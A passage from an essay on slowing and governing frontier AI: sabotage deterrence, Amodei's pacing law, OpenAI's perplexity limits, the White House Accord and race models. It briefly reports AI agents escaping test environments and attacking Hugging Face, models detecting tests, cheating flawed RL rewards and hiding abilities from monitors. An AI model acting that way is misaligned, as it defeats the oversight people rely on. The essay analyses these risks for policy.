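This approach is attractive partly because it needs very little trust. It discourages carelessness as well as attempts at conquest, because a rival has just as much reason to stop a project that might lose control of its AI. It also gives a government tempted by a Manhattan Project for AI good reason to reconsider, because nobody could keep a programme of that size secret.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak, however. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while here the threat is to stop something before it happens. A closer precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which destroyed the reactor. Iraq then started a larger weapons programme in secret.

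It is also much harder to tell when someone has crossed the line. Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a training run that will produce a dominant AI may look the same from outside as one that will produce a better coding assistant. One intelligence agency might put the chance of dominance at 5% and another at 50%, and both would be guessing. The country under suspicion could not easily disprove the suspicion without showing its rival how its best models work.

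Time pressure may also push states towards attack. During the Cold War neither superpower had to fire first, because each side's submarines could still retaliate after a nuclear strike. But a state can sabotage an AI project only until the project produces something able to defend itself. If officials think that moment is near but can't tell how near, waiting looks dangerous. The other side, expecting an attack, will bury its data centres or spread the work over many sites. Both responses make the threat of sabotage less effective, which gives the first state even more reason to act soon.

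Defenders of the idea can fairly answer that states have lived with vague red lines before, and that sabotage doesn't have to work forever to make a sudden rush seem not worth the risk. Spoiling a training run is also far less likely to start a war than bombing a building. But secret sabotage makes a poor warning, because if engineers blame a failed run on a software bug, their government learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. Open sabotage would make the warning clear, but it might mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power.

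Plan A uses the same vulnerability more safely by having the United States and China put their new data centres within each other's reach under a signed treaty. Without a treaty, deterrence might gain some time, but it might also start the war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. Deterrence would do nothing about gradual disempowerment, because no government would attack a rival over changes such as banks automating their lending.

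### Amodei's three steps

Threats of sabotage would not make anyone use the extra time well. Amodei's September 2026 essay starts from what researchers could do with that time. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of more capable AI. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He now thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, and that even one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

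Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He does not mean halting training. He proposes three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order.

A company would begin by giving a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Amodei suggests METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as one source of evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help judge whether its models were aligned. They would examine the training process as well as the finished models, because a model might hide a fault that its training would reveal. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks on behalf of regulators. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

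Embedded evaluators are the most useful part of the plan because they make other promises believable. Suppose two companies each promise that no AI will change the training of its successor until a person has reviewed the change. Neither can check the other's work, and each has reason to suspect the other of cheating. Evaluators working at both companies can tell each one whether its rival has kept its word without revealing how the rival's models work. But a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily could limit what they see or ask them to leave, so Amodei wants governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment.

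In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of this is legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a court might not make an exception for dangerous ones. Companies would therefore need the government's help even to slow down voluntarily.

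The last step is for democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate as far as possible, with serious attention to whether each side can verify what the other is doing. Amodei combines this step with continued export controls on China.

### From promises to a law

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five principles:

- Companies must assess the risks of their models.
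- Companies must test their models and submit to audits.
- Evaluators work inside the companies.
- Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Developers pace the frontier of AI.

A government would use risk assessments, audits and evaluators to learn what was happening inside the companies, and speed limits and pacing to act on what it found. Many people would support giving it the information without the power to act, but a government that could only watch would not be able to prevent a catastrophe.

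The word "full" in the fourth principle leaves room for companies to use AI in their research, as they all do now. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the aim as avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A law would have to define oversight. If an AI proposes 500 changes to its successor in a day and one engineer approves them all, a person has technically been involved but is unlikely to have checked each change carefully.

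Amodei still rejects a halt, unlike Miotti and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thinks stopping is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build AI first, and would deprive people of great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. This promise is reassuring, but Anthropic would make the decision itself, and it would lose a great deal of money by stopping.

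Anthropic's strategy relies on what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which companies compete to be safe because employees, customers and journalists reward safety. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain their reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

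His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he is hardly neutral. But something like a race to the top did happen in late November. On 22 November OpenAI published figures on its models that companies normally keep secret. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and it did so on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI, without a law requiring it. A company loses much less by publishing a graph than by delaying a product, though, so this is weak evidence that companies would also follow each other in slowing down.

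### A limit on how well a model predicts

The figures OpenAI published were perplexity scores, which its leaders want to use as a speed limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed this on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want competition to continue because it drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they would set evolving limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

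Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman don't rest their case on misalignment alone. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the post's claim that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI's safety work aims largely at alignment, which makes this a notable admission. It also moves the company closer to people who worry about gradual disempowerment, since a population can depend completely on an aligned AI.

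Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely tokens. At one half, it would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

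Prediction is a reasonable test of general ability because a model predicts the next line of a chemistry paper better if it has learned some chemistry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of a modern AI's intelligence comes from prediction, and that the many other methods developers use mostly harness it. He expects new transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. He expects the main current ways of checking alignment to get worse as models improve,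 partly because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

Unlike the compute limits that many treaty proposals rely on, perplexity would reflect much of the improvement from better algorithms, because a model that learned more from the same chips would also predict text better. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an employee of METR observes that a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

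The scores are hard to compare between companies, however. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each have a total of 300 units of surprise on the same page. If one splits the page into 400 tokens and the other into 600, their log-perplexities are 0.75 and 0.5, and the second looks far more capable. Developers could fix this by dividing total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still have to agree on a test passage that was not in any of their models' training data, which is hard when that data includes most of the internet.

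Perplexity also doesn't show how an AI's abilities compare with people's, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token. AI overtook people on this measure years ago, and no loss of control resulted. Someone would still have to decide which score corresponded to which danger, but Yudkowsky remarks in Mowshowitz's post that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

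### Kaplan's reply

The most detailed criticism came from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thanked Pachocki for sharing the figures, published Anthropic's own, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool but objected to using it as the basis for a limit.

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Perplexity measures only the first stage. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability.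 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's graph suggests the same problem on a larger scale. Mowshowitz reads it as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was much more capable, so a pretraining limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly all the progress of those three years. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then, and a limit would matter more now than in 2024.

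Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat. A company could stay within the limit by changing its training so that the loss is worse but the finished model is no weaker. Embedded evaluators might notice, since they would see the training process as well as the loss.

His most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to cause misalignment. A model rewarded for passing a test can learn to cheat on it. Anthropic has several thousand reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen speed limit could therefore slow AI progress while also making it more dangerous.

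*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. Ivanov and his co-workers compared open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity and found that their capability scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%). If the frontier would normally gain 20 points in a year, it might still gain about 10 under a cap. They therefore estimate that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. They doubt that the result applies fully to closed models, especially once companies had put all their effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

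Halving the speed would still be worth a lot to anyone who thinks a year or two matters. Pachocki also never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan wants to track perplexity together with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much the model speeds up AI research. The last two track dangers directly, but they are harder to measure than loss, and a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability.

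Altman and Brockman leave bigger questions open than the choice of measure. As Constantin notes, they don't propose a first limit, anyone to check that companies respect it, or a penalty for those that don't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since a limit that can change and has no number would let a company build whatever it was going to build anyway. The limit would start to constrain companies if they agreed on Pachocki's milestones before anyone knew whose model would reach it first.

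### The White House Accord

Six companies have already made one set of common promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an order, signed the same day, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the accord covers today's AI and has no provisions specific to superintelligence in the usual sense.

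The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

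The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on some, with no penalty for missing them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, both to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

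Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". One problem with self-policing is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and approved its accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed. An AI auditor also has a harder job than an accountant, because there is not yet an agreed standard for a safe model. And a company has the most to gain by breaking a voluntary promise when it is about to fall behind, which is also when people most need it to keep that promise.

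Companies sometimes act against their commercial interest. In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, and it says the pause hurt its competitive position. But it acted only after the escape, and only OpenAI knows how much the pause hurt. The dates in the accord also have some value, because on 1 January journalists and legislators can see which companies have hired an auditor and ask the others why they haven't. Some companies also want rules. Amodei wants a law, and OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

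The six companies signed the same accord but still disagree about risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that the way to make it safe was to develop it in the open. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if AI development slowed down, which is a reason to discount his view, but a similar objection could apply to an AI company that wants rules its smaller competitors may struggle to meet. Both men were able to sign the accord because it doesn't call for a slowdown.

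### How much time a slowdown at home can buy

If the American companies agreed to slow down with their government's approval but China did not, the AI Futures Project thinks the slowdown would gain only a few months. It calls this approach Plan C, and thinks its Plan A might gain a decade.

However much America slows its AI development, it can delay its progress only by the length of its lead before China catches up, assuming China keeps to its current pace. If America is seven months ahead and stops completely, China draws level in seven months. If America works at half its normal pace, China takes fourteen months to draw level, but America makes seven months' worth of progress in that time, so the delay is still only seven months. Amodei hopes for a delay of one or two years without giving up the American lead.

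Amodei could get more time if China slowed down too, even without an agreement, as Kokotajlo expects. If Chinese developers worked at half their normal pace while the Americans stopped, they would need fourteen months to catch up, which is within Amodei's range. Their pace would have to fall by about 70% to gain two years this way, and America would have no lead left at the end.

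## Whether competition makes loss of control more likely

Competition could raise or lower the risk of losing control. Developers who fear falling behind may take less care, so each AI they build is more likely to escape. But if one does escape, rivals with strong AIs of their own may be able to stop it, as people who favour a balance of power hope. Both effects could be real, and whether competition makes loss of control more likely overall depends on which is larger.

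### Why teams in a race cut safety

The standard model of the first effect comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and four variables decide how dangerous the race is:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill matters much more than taking risks.
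- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no chance of disaster). Each team chooses its own level.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams is n.

In the model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

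Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains εes/µ. In return, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

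es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. The number of teams matters because a team's carelessness can harm it only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. All five would be better off if they all took full precautions, since each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning. But a team that did this alone would probably lose to a less careful one.

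Information can make the race more dangerous. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they take full precautions when e (the hostility between them) is 1 and µ (how much capability matters) is 2. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions. If they also know each other's capability, the chance rises to 42%, because the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind. When the teams are less hostile and capability matters little, knowing each other's capability can instead lower the risk. With e and µ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

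Adding teams sometimes reduces the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and skill matters a lot (µ = 5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

### Later models

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. Later researchers have changed each of these assumptions.

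*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also affects who wins. If a small lead rarely decides the race, a team gains little by cutting safety, so it takes more care. Rivals are also safer when they know each other's capabilities, unless small leads are decisive. In this model, the race is more dangerous if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. That version fits loss of control better, since an AI doesn't have to be the most capable in the world to escape.

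The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the effect of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, hoping that the United States would give up the race. The Americans believed they were behind and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40, and the Soviet Union had four. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

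*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed total of industry resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it. The paper also complicates the case for limiting compute. Giving each firm more resources can make AI safer when there are few firms, because each can invest in both speed and safety, but it makes AI more dangerous when there are many.

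*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how racing affects the risk of catastrophe. In its scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Forcing every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without slowing down, would lower the chance only from 75% to 54%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so most of the benefit depends on the rule binding everyone.

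The 18 months and the 75% come from an AI Futures Project example, and Gan chose the strength of competition to make the companies race at that speed. The results therefore show how much a common rule could achieve if companies race this hard, but they are not evidence that companies do. Gan also finds an exception that supports the case for many systems. If every company immediately published everything it learned, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Still, the exception suggests that the reward for being first does more harm than the number of companies.

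Companies may also slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, where a disaster becomes possible once the leader's AI is too far advanced for current safety methods. If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may settle into either racing or holding back, and if it is great enough, endless racing is no longer stable. But the firms in the model agree about how great the danger is. A real executive who puts the risk at 1% may keep going when a rival who puts it at 20% wants to stop.

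Each firm also needs to see what the other is doing. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so", and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what stops such people from pausing. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If they learn slowly, both may race until disaster. Learning faster doesn't always help, because a firm that can check quickly may wait for its rival to stop first.

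Information can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on what teams learn about their rivals. Armstrong and colleagues consider what happens when teams know how capable their rivals are, and a leader who sees a close rival has reason to hurry. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which gives them a reason to stop too. Amodei's embedded evaluators could supply this second kind of information.

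### Five developers or one

A simple calculation shows how good rivals would have to be at containing an escaped AI. All the inputs are invented. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance, over some period, of losing control of an AI that would do permanent harm if nobody stopped it. If these failures are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers has one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which is 2% for one developer and 9.6% for five. Now suppose that rivals contain the AI 80% of the time. Each developer's chance of an uncontained failure falls to 0.4%, and the total for all five is about 2.0%. That is the same as for a single developer with no rivals to help. The next table shows what happens to the five if competition makes each of them more or less careful, or if rivals are better or worse at containment.

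| Each developer's chance of failure | Rivals contain 95% | Rivals contain 80% | Rivals contain 50% | Rivals contain none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (competition improves safety) | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 2% (no effect) | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 4% (racing doubles the risk) | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 18.5% |

If competition multiplies each developer's risk by k, and the risks are small, n developers are as safe as one when rivals contain about 1 − 1/(nk) of failures. With five developers, rivals must contain 80% of failures if competition has no effect on each developer's risk, 90% if it doubles the risk, and 60% if it halves it. Common rules that stopped the race could reduce the five developers' combined risk from 3.9% back to 2.0% without merging any of them.

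If the developers' AIs have the same flaws, adding more developers helps less. Suppose half of each developer's 2% comes from a flaw that all five share, so that their AIs fail together and none is left to contain the others. Even if rivals contained 95% of the other failures, the total risk would be about 1.2% instead of 0.5%. Adding more rivals could not bring it below the 1% from the shared flaw. The AIs could also share a blind spot that keeps them from noticing when one of them has gone wrong, which would lower the 95%.

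Developers also differ in how careful they are. If four have a 1% chance of failure and the fifth has a 6% chance, the total chance of failure before containment is 9.7%, almost the same as when all five have a 2% chance. Making the first four perfectly safe would still leave a 6% chance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if most developers try to act responsibly, they may disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may determine the outcome. It calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

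The comparison also assumes that the single developer is as safe as each of the five, and it may not be. A Western project that raced against China could have a 4% chance of failure, and one that ignored its critics could have a higher one. Five developers, each with a 2% chance of failure and with 80% of failures contained, would then be safer.

### Whether competition has made companies less careful

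Several AI companies have weakened or failed to keep safety commitments while competing for the lead. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team the next year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers were given to examine new models from months to days. That month OpenAI published a safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but the clause makes its precautions depend partly on how careful its rivals are.

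In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties more capable models to stronger safeguards. In *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, Voss (2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. Anthropic was founded on safety, so this is some evidence that good intentions don't protect a developer from competition.

Companies have sometimes held back despite competition. Voss also reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after GPT-6 Astra received a "Critical" cybersecurity rating under the company's own framework, although this cut off some customers in the middle of their work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and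 security could keep up. But Anthropic was among the leaders and was in a better position to wait than a company that was behind. A company that pauses releases can also still train stronger models and use them internally. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress of this kind makes it harder for rivals to hold back.

None of these cases shows what the company would have done without rivals. OpenAI might have shortened its tests to save money, and Anthropic might have changed its policy because the old one was impractical. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is also little evidence on how well several leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

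Experiments can hold other factors constant, but only in a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

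In Fernández Domingos and Han's planned tests, people were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict what they chose. But a round-by-round analysis of the 338 players found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. In one version of the analysis, this multiplied the odds by about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was weaker and depended on the method of analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns only after the planned tests found no effects, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI company that loses control may harm everyone.

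Competition can make products safer when customers notice the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies an AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and its rivals gain. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would be most profitable for the industry as a whole. The company that supplies the AI may still spend too little, because part of the benefit of its spending goes to the agencies.

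Tsoy deals with ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophes, which reverse the incentive. A careful travel agency wins customers from a careless one after a scandal, but a careful AI company gains nothing when a careless one causes a catastrophe that ruins both. Competition is therefore likely to produce polite, reliable chatbots whether or not it produces AIs that people can control. Reliability and control overlap somewhat, since customers don't want an agent that disobeys them or deletes their files. But customers can't easily tell whether an AI would resist shutdown in a situation that has never come up, and the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for depends on outsiders being able to tell.

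### Whether rivals could contain a failing AI

AIs from different companies have similar faults more often than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Another 2025 study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

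Wrong answers on tests are only a rough guide to whether one company's AI would notice that another's was deceiving people. Still, the trend is worrying, because the most capable AIs would have to contain each other. Dangerous behaviour has also appeared at more than one company at once, as in the escapes of July 2026.

The way companies catch up may make this worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a follower can train its AI on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. A stolen model has all the faults of the original, and one trained on the original's outputs may have picked up some of them. The rivals close enough to contain the leader's AI could therefore be the ones whose AIs are most like it. Governments that want a real balance of power should care about how differently companies build and train their AIs, not only how many companies there are.

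Even if two AIs have different faults, one can contain the other only if defence keeps up with attack. AI can help developers remove flaws before release, as Buterin hopes, but it also helps attackers find the flaws that remain. Suppose an attacker and a software company find the same flaw on Monday. The attacker can use it that night. The company may publish a fix on Tuesday, but a hospital that has to test every update may not install it for three weeks. AI is therefore likely to help defenders most in services that one company can update everywhere at once, and least in old equipment that thousands of owners maintain.

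Recent events in cybersecurity fit this picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, the US government and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, called for a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Evidently, fierce rivals can cooperate on defence when they are all in danger. But replacing the encryption in banks, phones and power stations takes much longer than issuing a warning. Hurried repairs can also do damage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, mentions another weekly rise in computer failures. The affected organisations blamed most of these on problems such as AI overloading their systems or urgent patches crashing them, rather than on attacks.

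Mowshowitz thinks the consequences of such advances could be much worse if the closed models of American companies didn't have a large lead, because attackers would then have equally good AI. This is a problem for the idea of a balance of power, which requires a small gap between rivals. A few evenly matched companies well ahead of everyone else would meet both conditions, but that arrangement would also give the leaders the most reason to race.

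Five competing developers would need to contain 80% of one another's AI failures to match the risk from one equally careful developer, and more if they were racing. Nobody has a good estimate of how often they would succeed. A rate of 80% seems possible if the failing AI is no more capable than its rivals' AIs and needs rented servers, since the servers' owners can cut it off. That rate seems much too high for a superintelligence that has secretly improved itself for months. Competition therefore probably makes an irreversible loss of control more likely, although it may well reduce the damage from lesser failures. This is a reason to restrain the race, but it supports a single project only if that project would be about as careful as the companies it replaced.

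### Whether a race has a winner

People who want their country to race usually accept that racing is dangerous but think losing would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even the winner would not be safe. They list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in the collapse of society, and gradual disempowerment. Solving alignment removes only the first. If, for illustration, each risk had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23%, or 19% for a winner that had completely solved alignment.

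This is a good argument against treating AGI as a finish line, but a decisive victory would remove some of the five risks. Preventive war is a danger because states have rivals, and rivalry drives much of gradual disempowerment. A state that dominated the world could end both by ending the competition. Its dominance would also make misuse far more dangerous, since nobody could stop its leaders from doing what they liked. The five risks therefore weaken the case for racing most if the winner gets only a modest lead, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think is more likely. They suggest that AI at step thirty on some scale of capability might dominate AI at step fifteen, but not AI at step twenty-nine.

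They also argue that a race wastes safety research. Testing an AI for dangerous abilities is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when it finds them. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next. Supporters of a race answer that researchers need more capable AIs to learn how to align them. Both arguments can be right, because a slower developer would still reach those AIs and would have longer to work with each.

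Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how these points change a state's incentives by giving each outcome a value and revising the values as they go.

| What happens | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the risks | After doubting total victory | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
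| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The last column is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by doing what the other does. With the values in that column, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the values means much, so the one-third figure is an illustration.

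In the third column, even after all the warnings about risk and the doubts about victory, racing serves a state as well as holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. A state gets a positive reason for restraint only at the last step, when the value of neither racing rises from 3 to 5. That rise depends on the two states cooperating, for instance on safety research and on checking that neither is cheating.

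Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention one other argument for the same conclusion but set it aside. If a race between two states were likely enough to end in human extinction, it would be worse for each of them than letting the other win. A state that believed this should hold back even if it were certain that its rival would not.

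## Whether a single authority could be trusted with its power

States that agree not to race still need someone to enforce the agreement, and whoever does so might abuse that power. Governments have always carried this danger, but rulers have also always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Machines that obeyed the plotters would have stormed the building, so an authority that relied on such machines would not face this check on its power.

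### Replacing the people who might refuse

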